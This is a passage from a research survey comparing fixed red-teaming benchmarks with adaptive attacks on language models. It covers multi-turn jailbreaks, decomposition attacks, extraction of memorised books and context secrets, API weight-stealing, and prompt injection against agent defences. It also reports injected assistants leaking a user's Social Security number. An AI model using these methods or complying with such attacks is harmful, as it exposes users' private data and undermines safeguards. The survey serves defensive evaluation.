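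The largest difference is in which attackers count. Villa and colleagues keep cryptography's requirement that a system withstand every attacker with feasible computing time. They show that if a model and a separate filter each meet their definition, the combination does too, but nobody knows how to prove that a real model or filter meets it. A red team can test a system only against the attackers it has. Anthropic's bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

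## What an attacker extracts

An attacker can extract several different things from a language model, but only the plaintext from a decryption oracle. A test designed for one kind of extraction from a model may miss the others.

| What the attacker wants | What a fixed test usually records | What adaptive access can add |
|---|---|---|
| An answer the model should refuse | whether each reply fulfils the request | follow-up messages that build on earlier replies |
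| Knowledge pieced together from many answers | nothing, if each reply looks harmless | questions that fill the gaps left by earlier answers |
| Memorised training text | whether the model continues a short passage exactly | retries, and settings tuned to the model |
| Hidden instructions or private data | whether a reply states the secret | questions chosen to fit what the attacker has already worked out |
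| Facts about the weights | nothing | little, since random prompts may be enough |

### Refused answers and removed knowledge

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professional red-teamers attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, through a chat interface. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and a language model accepted it. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks for comparison.

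| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (alters the model's internal activity) | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT (adversarial training on internal activity) | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA (trains the model to refuse partway through an answer) | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The difference between the last two columns doesn't measure the gain from adaptivity, because at least one of the automated attacks, PAIR, also rewrites its prompts after reading the replies. All six automated attacks were also limited to a single turn, while the humans could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the humans' successes took more than one turn. The humans had no limit on queries, while some of the automated attacks could use the model's weights.

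The human results also changed the order of the defences. The developers of a fourth defence, CYGNET, had reported that no automated attack of this kind broke it, which made it look safer than RR. The red-teamers broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests, well above their rate on RR. (The two tests of CYGNET may have used different system prompts, so the 0% and 70.4% aren't strictly comparable.)

Developers can also use machine unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to the same Llama model, and its score on a multiple-choice biosecurity test fell. They then turned 43 of the questions into open ones and gave the red-teamers 240 hours in total. The red-teamers recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, so the lower test score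 showed only that the model no longer produced it in multiple-choice format. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, so an expert might have recovered more.

### Knowledge spread over many answers

Suppose a chatbot has the location of a birthday present, which is in one of 16 lockers arranged in four rows of four, and instructions not to reveal it. The chatbot won't name the locker, but it will answer four other questions: whether the present is in the top two rows, whether it is in an odd-numbered row, whether it is in the left two columns and whether it is in an odd-numbered column. Together the four answers identify the locker, but each one alone leaves eight possibilities, so a judge who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them.

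Anyone could write these four questions in advance. As with Ada's hundred questions, a benchmark that sent them could report no successes even though the answers revealed the secret. This is a scoring error, and adaptive queries wouldn't correct it.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose scoring what the attacker has learned instead. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before the conversation, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

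p′ × log(p′/p).

The logarithm measures how much the conversation has raised the attacker's confidence, and the factor p′ reduces the score if he is still unsure. Without that factor, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. For the lockers, with logarithms to base 2, the leakage grows like this:

| Answers received | Lockers left | p′ | Leakage |
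|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If an evaluator scored each answer separately, starting from 16 lockers each time, the four scores would add up to 0.5, an eighth of the true figure.

Scoring answers separately can even give a total leakage of zero when the answers together reveal the secret. Suppose the present is in either a red box or a blue one. One reply is that the box is the same colour as its ribbon, and another is that the ribbon is red. Neither reply alone makes either box more likely, but together they show that the present is in the red one. The bound that Glukhov and colleagues prove for total leakage therefore has an extra term for the dependence between answers.

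The tests used biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a larger model guarded by the same filter, and combined the answers. In the biology tests, average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an adapted version of PAIR, which tried to get a direct answer. With a different attacking model, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. The filter also intervened less often than it did against PAIR. With the first attacking model, it intervened about 0.3 times per attack, compared with 1.2 for PAIR. In the chemistry tests, the method's lead over PAIR with the first attacking model was small enough to be due to chance.

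Both methods were adaptive, so the comparison shows the value of asking for parts of an answer but doesn't isolate the value of reading replies. The leakage score also depends on what the attacker already knows, since an expert who knows most of the answer will gain little from replies that would teach a beginner a great deal.

A provider must give up some usefulness to cap leakage. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that randomly returns blank replies. If the worst possible answer leaks 0.5 and the provider allows only 0.1 per query, the system can answer only one query in five, and honest users lose four-fifths of its value wherever the rule applies.

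### Memorised training text

Models memorise some of their training text. The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works poorly on chatbots, which tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. The text may still be in the weights. In 2023, a team led by Nasr used a repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT 3.5 output memorised text, including one verbatim string of more than 4,000 characters.

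Ahmed and colleagues went after whole books. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the continuation. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. For the other two models, the researchers sent randomly altered copies of the request until one worked. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

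| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book extracted | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Most of the other books yielded 10% or less. As a check, the team tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

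Most of the queries weren't adaptive in the sense used here, because the alterations were random and the later messages just asked for more. Ahmed and colleagues did adapt their set-up, using pilot runs to choose settings such as reply length for each model. Because those settings differed, they warn against using the table to rank the models.

GPT-4.1's 4% also reflects the procedure more than what the model had memorised. The model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, although this also required supplying the first sentence of every chapter. A benchmark that sends each request once would record those refusals as final.

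The standard 50-token test can therefore miss the extraction of a nearly complete book. It can also make a leak look more serious than it is, because a single 50-token match, about 38 words, counts as a full success.

### Secrets in the context

A model's context is all the text it processes when it writes a reply, including hidden instructions and any private data about the user. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a secret number in the context of eight commercial models and told them never to reveal it. None revealed it in 160 direct requests, so a fixed test would have given all eight a perfect score.

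The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the replies. They could produce as much training data as they liked by giving their own secrets to the same commercial model. With two-digit secrets, the small model guessed correctly every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They think this works because a model protecting a number avoids writing it. For example, a bot might pick two-digit numbers evenly at random, from 00 to 99, but always skip its secret, 47. A short list reveals little because it leaves out most numbers anyway. But after 1,000 numbers, the chance that even one number other than 47 is still missing is only about 0.4%. Real models don't pick numbers evenly, so the attacker needs a trained guesser to distinguish a suppressed number from one the model rarely uses.

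More forceful instructions can make the leak worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, a long and emphatic confidentiality policy raised the share of recovered digits from about 5%, no better than chance, to 64%.

Fairoze and colleagues tried to extract four-digit secrets from eight models, using either fixed prompts or prompts that depended on the digits recovered so far. Adapting the prompts raised the share of secrets recovered in full from 44% to 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 44% to 23% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who used only the adaptive method on Gemini would have recovered about half as many secrets as with the fixed prompts. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, resisted both methods at this length.

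In the previous section's terms, training the guesser on secrets the attacker created is lunchtime practice, and choosing each prompt based on the digits already recovered makes the attack fully adaptive.

Fairoze and colleagues also used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode its user's nine-digit Social Security number in a feature of its text that the attacker could count. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also wrote out the number in 69 of its 70 trials, so a judge that searched the output for it would have detected the leak. Gemini never wrote it out, so the same judge would have reported a success rate of 0% on Gemini when the true rate was 41%.

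These experiments cover numbers and yes-or-no facts about a user. Fairoze and colleagues didn't try to recover free text, such as a full set of hidden instructions or the kind of hidden reasoning that Anvil extracted.

### Facts about the weights

An attacker can learn about a model's weights from replies that contain nothing harmful. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on services that returned numerical scores for possible next tokens.

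Before choosing a token, a model computes h internal numbers, where h is typically a few thousand. Its final layer turns them into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Each list of scores is therefore a mixture of only h underlying patterns. If h were 2, the attacker could get every later list by combining the first two. In general, he finds h by sending more than h random prompts, collecting the scores and counting how many lists he gets before every new one is a combination of earlier ones. The same data also give him the final layer, up to a change of coordinates.

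For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions (h) were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The APIs returned only the top few scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct each full list from several queries with different settings. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

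The basic attack doesn't benefit from adaptivity, since the attacker can choose all the random prompts in advance. A safety benchmark would still miss the attack, however many prompts it included, because a judge of harmful content wouldn't flag any of the replies.

The final layer is a small part of a model, and an attacker who wants a working copy may not need the weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes training open models to imitate commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers used in search. The copies behave much like the originals but don't reveal the originals' weights.

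### Successes that contain nothing useful

Besides missing vulnerabilities, red-teaming tests can count successes that would be of no use to an attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then had five people rate 1,361 answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and compared these ratings with those of automatic judges. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it also tended to reverse the human ranking of jailbreaks (correlation −0.39). HarmBench's judge scored answers only 0.01 too high on average, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low.

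Souly and colleagues' own judge, StrongREJECT, first decides whether the model refused. If it didn't, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. An answer that complies but has no content therefore scores 0. The judge's scores were also about 0.01 too high on average. Nguyen and colleagues still used its rubric in 2026, in a version that instructs the judge to choose the higher score when in doubt.

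Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks often yield empty answers because they make the model less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to requests to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

This is only partly reassuring. The best single jailbreak scored 0.74 on GPT-4o, and most scored far lower. But when the researchers took the highest score among the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average was 0.95. Picking the highest of many imperfect scores inflates the result somewhat, but an attacker who can recognise a good answer can ignore the empty ones.

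It is hard to tell how good a harmful answer is, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, through instructions or further training, and then jailbroke them. They define the jailbreak tax as

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy,

where the second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. On primary-school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B originally got 94% right. The costliest jailbreak, PAIR, took away about 91% of that, which leaves an accuracy of roughly 8%. Other methods cost almost nothing, including one that fills the prompt with example dialogues.

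The researchers also reworded maths problems to involve things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them under its ordinary safeguards. Two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In the Llama tests, some ways of undoing the refusal training restored nearly all of the original accuracy, so the loss wasn't an inevitable result of that training.

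Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak works and how much it reduces accuracy, so a ranking by attack success rate can put a less useful jailbreak above a more useful one. Suppose a model normally gets 94% of questions right. Jailbreak A gets it to answer 99% of them but has a jailbreak tax of 90%, which lowers its accuracy on those answers to 9.4%. Jailbreak B gets it to answer only 20% but has no tax. The model then answers about 9% of all the questions correctly under A and about 19% under B.

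### When the error changes direction

The benchmark shortfall is the best success rate any adaptive attacker could reach within a given query budget, minus the benchmark's score. Suppose a benchmark tries 100 requests and its judge counts 30 successes, but only 10 of them contain a useful answer. Also suppose that no fixed list with the same budget would get useful answers to more than 10 requests, while the best adaptive attacker would get them to 20.

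If success means a useful answer, the shortfall is 20 − 30 = −10 percentage points, so the benchmark overstates the danger. The gain from adaptivity is still 20 − 10 = +10 points. The shortfall, unlike the gain, can be negative because it also includes the judge's mistakes.

Now suppose the adaptive attacker could also piece together useful answers to another 25 requests from replies that each look harmless. If those count as successes, the attacker's success rate is 45%, and the same benchmark score of 30% is 15 points too low.

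## Fixed and adaptive results on the same systems

Several research teams have run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same system, which gives the most direct evidence of how inaccurate a fixed benchmark can be. The adaptive attack usually succeeded more often, sometimes by more than 90 percentage points. These figures are differences between particular attacks, since nobody can test the best possible attacker or the best possible fixed list. In most of the studies, the adaptive attacker also had more tries.

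### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and the attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Eight of the defences protect AI agents from prompt injection, and for these the researchers also ran a fixed test of their own. They kept the agent, the defence and a set of 80 AgentDojo cases the same, and changed the attack. The fixed test used one stock injection template. In the adaptive test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote injections, received feedback on what the agent did with them and revised them, for up to 800 queries per case. These are the success rates on two of the agents:

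| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

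Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off outside text from trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run. The other four defenses are filters.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test gave 0% in every row, including the one with no defence, so a developer relying on it could not have told whether any of the defences had an effect. Under search, the rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

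The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model itself to ignore instructions in outside data. Its developers had reported a success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with their fixed template and 96% with the search.

They also report that the attack success rate against the two prompt-based defences rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with the search. The 1% is for Spotlighting running on a MetaSecAlign model, where the search reached 99%. The table shows a much higher fixed rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro and a much lower search rate on GPT-5 Mini, so the size of the gap depends on the model as well as the defence.

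PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 71%. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, down from 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance may be due to the agent getting less done overall.

The search depended on informative feedback. Nasr and colleagues had a second model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. They decided against scoring attempts only as successes or failures because that would have made the search close to random guessing, as with the password oracle. Against the filters, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't see.

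Even so, many successes needed little feedback. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the median successful search took 13 queries. The search generated eight candidates at a time, so half of the successes came within the first two batches, before the attacker had seen many replies. The median was 37 queries against MetaSecAlign and 110 against MELON on GPT-5 Mini.

Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no description of the defence, and in 95% when it had a full one. An attacker who writes a fixed list of queries and never reads a reply could use the same description.

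For the remaining four defences, the researchers compared their own attacks with the developers' published results. Their main method, reinforcement learning, succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model against known attacks. It also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ and Data Sentinel, two defences against prompt injection. These attacks used the models' numerical scores as well as their text.

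The Data Sentinel run shows how an attacker can adapt. For the first part of training, the attacker's prompts failed and its scores stayed low. The attacker then found a few prompts that partly worked, refined them quickly and settled on one that exploited details of the defence.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their injections. On 29 combinations of task, defence and model that both had attacked, the search succeeded on 69% and the humans collectively on 100%. The human result pools the attempts of what may have been hundreds of people per combination, while the search had one run at each. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

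Most individual submissions failed. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with MELON, for example, only 0.3% succeeded. A success rate per submission would have made the agent look very safe, even though at least one person's attack succeeded.

The researchers left out one family of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside data. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so in most of the chosen cases the attack was bound to fail however many replies the attacker read. However, such agents can handle only some kinds of task.

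### MetaSecAlign's two gaps

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on small open-weight models. It tests seven defences on Qwen3-4B against five fixed templates and six adaptive attacks, again using AgentDojo tasks. The most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack.

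The increases varied widely around the average. The rate for PIGuard rose from 5.7% to 50%, while the rate for Prompt Sandwiching rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average increase was 11.5 percentage points.

However, the cases changed along with the attacks. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which are resource-intensive, ran on 40. He and colleagues chose those 40 because the undefended model had already failed on them under at least one of six simpler templates. Using easier cases would raise the success rate even if the attack stayed the same.

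Some of the adaptive attacks were also weak. Because of how the cases were selected, an attacker who tried all six simple templates on the undefended model would succeed on all 40, while the best adaptive attack succeeded on 23. The rise from 21.7% to 41.8% could therefore be too large a measure of what adaptation adds, because of the easier cases, or too small, because better attackers exist.

The gap that He and colleagues report also depends on comparing the most successful attack of each kind. On the undefended Qwen model, the average fixed template succeeded 33.3% of the time and the average adaptive attack 32.1%, so an evaluator who picked one adaptive attack at random might have found no gap.

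MetaSecAlign appears in both studies, with very different results:

| Test of MetaSecAlign | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers, on AgentDojo | 2% | not compared here |
| Nasr and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter Llama model | 5% | 96% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 4.5% | 25% |

The fixed results agree closely, but the gap between fixed and adaptive results is 91 points in one study and about 20 in the other. The 25% adaptive result comes from a search modelled on the one Nasr and colleagues used, but limited to 200 queries instead of 800. That limit can't explain much of the difference, because Nasr and colleagues' median of 37 queries implies that they had broken about half of their cases by then, twice the other search's success rate after 200.

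Chance is not a plausible explanation either. Ten successes in 40 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40% for the true rate, and because the 40 cases were vulnerable ones, they should have favoured the attacker. The remaining possible explanations are the protected model, the model that wrote the attacks and details of the set-up, but we can't separate their effects using these two studies. A low fixed score for MetaSecAlign was therefore easy to reproduce, but it was a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

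RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains a model to check each action against the user's request. Its worst result on Qwen3-4B was 3.3% with fixed attacks and 7.5% (three of the 40 cases) with adaptive ones. If this holds up, the gap between fixed and adaptive results can be small for a well-designed defence.

Results from developers who run adaptive attacks on their own defences call for caution. JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity, and its developers had reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B even for an attack modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) modified the same kind of attack differently and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, and 53.4% at best. Both attacks were adaptive and had access to the model's internals, so the earlier 0% reflected a weak attack. Derya and Sunar then built a replacement and could break it only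 7% of the time, using 13 times as much computation. The 7% result, like the one for RETA, still needs testing by someone who didn't design the defence.

### Templates, persuasion and tree search

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested several attacks on three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Each attack used the same 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and was evaluated by the same judges, so the results can be compared across attacks.

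The fixed attacks included six stock templates that disguise a request, for example by encoding it or splitting it up. In another attack, a model rewrote each request once, using ordinary persuasion, without seeing any reply. Franco sometimes groups this attack with the adaptive ones, but it is a fixed-list attack by the definition used here. The main adaptive attack was a tree search, in which a model writes several prompts, keeps those that come closest to success, and writes new prompts based on them.

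On Opus 4.8, the templates succeeded 0.17% of the time and tree search 8.52%, about 50 times as often. On Fable 5, the rates were 0.04% and 5.02%, a ratio of about 139. These ratios are misleading because the rates have different denominators. Each of the 7,826 requests counted as six template attempts, one for each template, for a total of 46,956, but as only one attempt in the tree search.

We can compare the two attacks by the number of requests on which each succeeded. The templates had 80 successes on Opus 4.8. If each was on a different request, they covered 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.02%. If they fell on as few requests as possible, with up to six per request, they covered 14, or 0.18%. By the same calculation, the 17 successes on Fable 5 covered between three and 17 requests, or 0.04% to 0.22%.

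| Attack | Reads replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, per attempt | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Templates, per request | no | at most 1.02% | at most 0.22% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion, per request | no | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, per request | yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Measured per request, tree search still did much better than the templates. It had 667 successes against at most 80 on Opus 4.8, at least eight times as many, and 393 against at most 17 on Fable 5, at least 23 times as many. On each model, though, the corrected ratio could be as little as a sixth of the original one.

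The tree search also had more tries. It was set to create three branches per prompt and keep up to four prompts at each of three levels. With these settings, the standard version of the algorithm can send up to 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts per request, compared with six for the templates.

In Franco's breakdown by step, just over half of the adaptive search's successes came at the first step (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These totals differ slightly from the final confirmed counts. In the standard algorithm, the attacking model writes its first prompts before the target has answered anything. If the study's version did the same, about half of the apparent benefit of adaptive search came from prompts that could have been on a fixed list. Those prompts would have had an advantage over the templates because a capable model wrote them for each particular request.

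Results on Fable 5.1 show how much the choice of fixed attack matters. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 597 requests and tree search on 685, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. On requests about crime and economic harm, persuasion did better, at 15.7% against 11.3%. The best adaptive attacker can't do worse than a fixed list of queries, so tree search understated what adaptation could achieve in that category.

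On Fable 5, a benchmark built from the same kind of persuasion would have given a score of 0.42%, compared with 5.02% from search. No single correction would convert persuasion scores to search scores for both models.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, with a newer attacking model. A stronger attacker could account for part of the rise between the two, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is weaker. Within each column, though, the persuasion and search attacks used the same attacking model.

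### What the five judges changed

Judging was more careful in Franco's study than in most. A fast scorer first flagged possible successes during the attack. Five models from five companies then judged each flagged answer, which counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of them found it harmful.

The panel rejected many of the successes the first scorer flagged. On Opus 4.8, it confirmed 54% of the flagged answers from tree search but only 15.5% of those from PAIR, another adaptive attack. Counting every flagged answer would have given more than six times as many PAIR successes.

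The judges themselves disagreed a good deal. Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four ranged from 58% to 67%. The rule for combining their votes therefore has a large effect. These are the results for persuasion and tree search taken together:

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
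| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is safest under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. The rates change even more than the ranking. The rate on Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest.

A panel can remove false successes but can't add real ones that the first scorer missed, so the reported rates are lower bounds by the panel's standard. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand. In a small hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge who read only the opening would have marked them as safe.

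### Fifteen rounds against one

For *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) wrote 21 scenarios in which an agent has to protect something, such as a password or the result of a paper review, and used code to check whether the attack had worked. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three, including itself, for a total of 945 runs. An attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the target's earlier replies, but the target had no memory of previous rounds.

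After one round, the success rates were 0% on Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% on Gemini. After 15 rounds, they were 7.9% on Opus, 9.5% on GPT-5.4 and 16.8% on Gemini. The one-round and 15-round figures come from the same runs, so the scenarios, models and checks are identical. A conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the 15 rounds.

More tries alone could explain much of this rise. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's result. For Opus and GPT-5.4, none of the 315 runs succeeded in the first round, but that is still compatible with a success rate of nearly 1% per attempt.

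Jain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, on three of the scenarios, in which every attacker had 15 tries. Attackers who could see their earlier prompts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those who could see neither succeeded in none of 36. Because the number of tries was the same, this is the best evidence in any of these studies that information from earlier attempts helps.

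The experiment probably overstates the gain from adaptivity, though. An attacker that can't see its earlier prompts may keep sending similar ones, while someone writing a list of 15 would vary them. The experiment was also small, and two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the agent approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

The adaptive result again depended on the attacker. When Opus was the target, Opus as the attacker succeeded in 15 of 105 runs (14.3%), while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 105 (2.9%).

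Jain and colleagues also saved the prompts from 62 successful adaptive runs and sent them again, unchanged, as fixed lists. The replayed prompts worked in 67% of trials against the model they had been developed on and in 12% against the other two models. Transfer varied widely between pairs of models. Sequences developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only six of 114.

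A benchmark of saved attacks may thus be a fair test of the model they came from but very easy for other models. Even on the original model, a third of the trials failed, so replaying each attack only once would underestimate the risk.

### When more turns lower the score

A longer test doesn't always give a higher score. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Their single-turn test used 2,006 prompts per model. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt over a conversation. Eight of the models had success rates that differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two tests, but not all in the same direction. These are some of the results, rounded to whole percentages:

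| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

All three Nova models had lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, but this result applies only to the particular attacks and prompts used.

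The two tests had only the models in common. Cisco's researchers had deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and the multi-turn test covered a different set of topics. The multi-turn rate is also measured per attack, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher than the rate in the table.

Whether a model can remember earlier rounds may also matter. In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when the models started afresh each round, but the same attackers succeeded in only 17 of 54 when the models could see the earlier rounds. Seeing the whole conversation may make a suspicious pattern easier to recognise. Nobody has tested whether memory explains the Nova results, but the experiment does show that an attacker who opens a new chat for each attempt may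 do better than one who stays in the same conversation.

Conley and Chang's results therefore don't measure the gain from adaptivity, but they do show that a model's single-turn score is a poor predictor of its multi-turn score. Nova 2 Lite does far worse than GPT-5.4 on the single-turn test, yet it is the safest of the 15 models on the multi-turn test, where GPT-5.4 ranks in the middle.

### An old jailbreak that still worked

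On some models, a fixed attack already succeeds every time. In the FAR.AI report *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on dangerous requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all the requests in plain form. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on every request.

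This model would have received a perfect safety score on a benchmark of plain requests, but one fixed prompt succeeded on every request, so adaptive attacks could not raise the success rate any further. The developer would have found the problem by replaying known attacks on the old model.

Struppek and colleagues jailbroke the model 99.6% of the time with each of two other attacks. They estimate that these took 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, compared with 15 for the public attack. They also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers weren't the useless ones that some judges count as successes.

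The result contrasts sharply with the 12% transfer rate that Jain and colleagues found between models from different companies.

### The comparisons side by side

In this table, a "try" is one attempt to get past the safeguards. Only the second experiment by Jain and colleagues gave both attackers the same number of tries.

| Study and system | Held constant | Varied | Fixed or first try | Adaptive |
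|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, MetaSecAlign | model, defence, cases | attack, tries | 5% | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro | model, defence, cases | attack, tries | 0% | 71% |
| He and colleagues, seven defences on Qwen3-4B | model, defences | attack, tries, choice of cases | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Franco, Opus 4.8, templates and search | model, requests, judges | attack, tries | at most 1.02% | 8.52% |
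| Franco, Fable 5, templates and search | model, requests, judges | attack, tries | at most 0.22% | 5.02% |
| Franco, Fable 5.1, persuasion and search | model, requests, judges | attack, tries | 7.63% | 8.75% |
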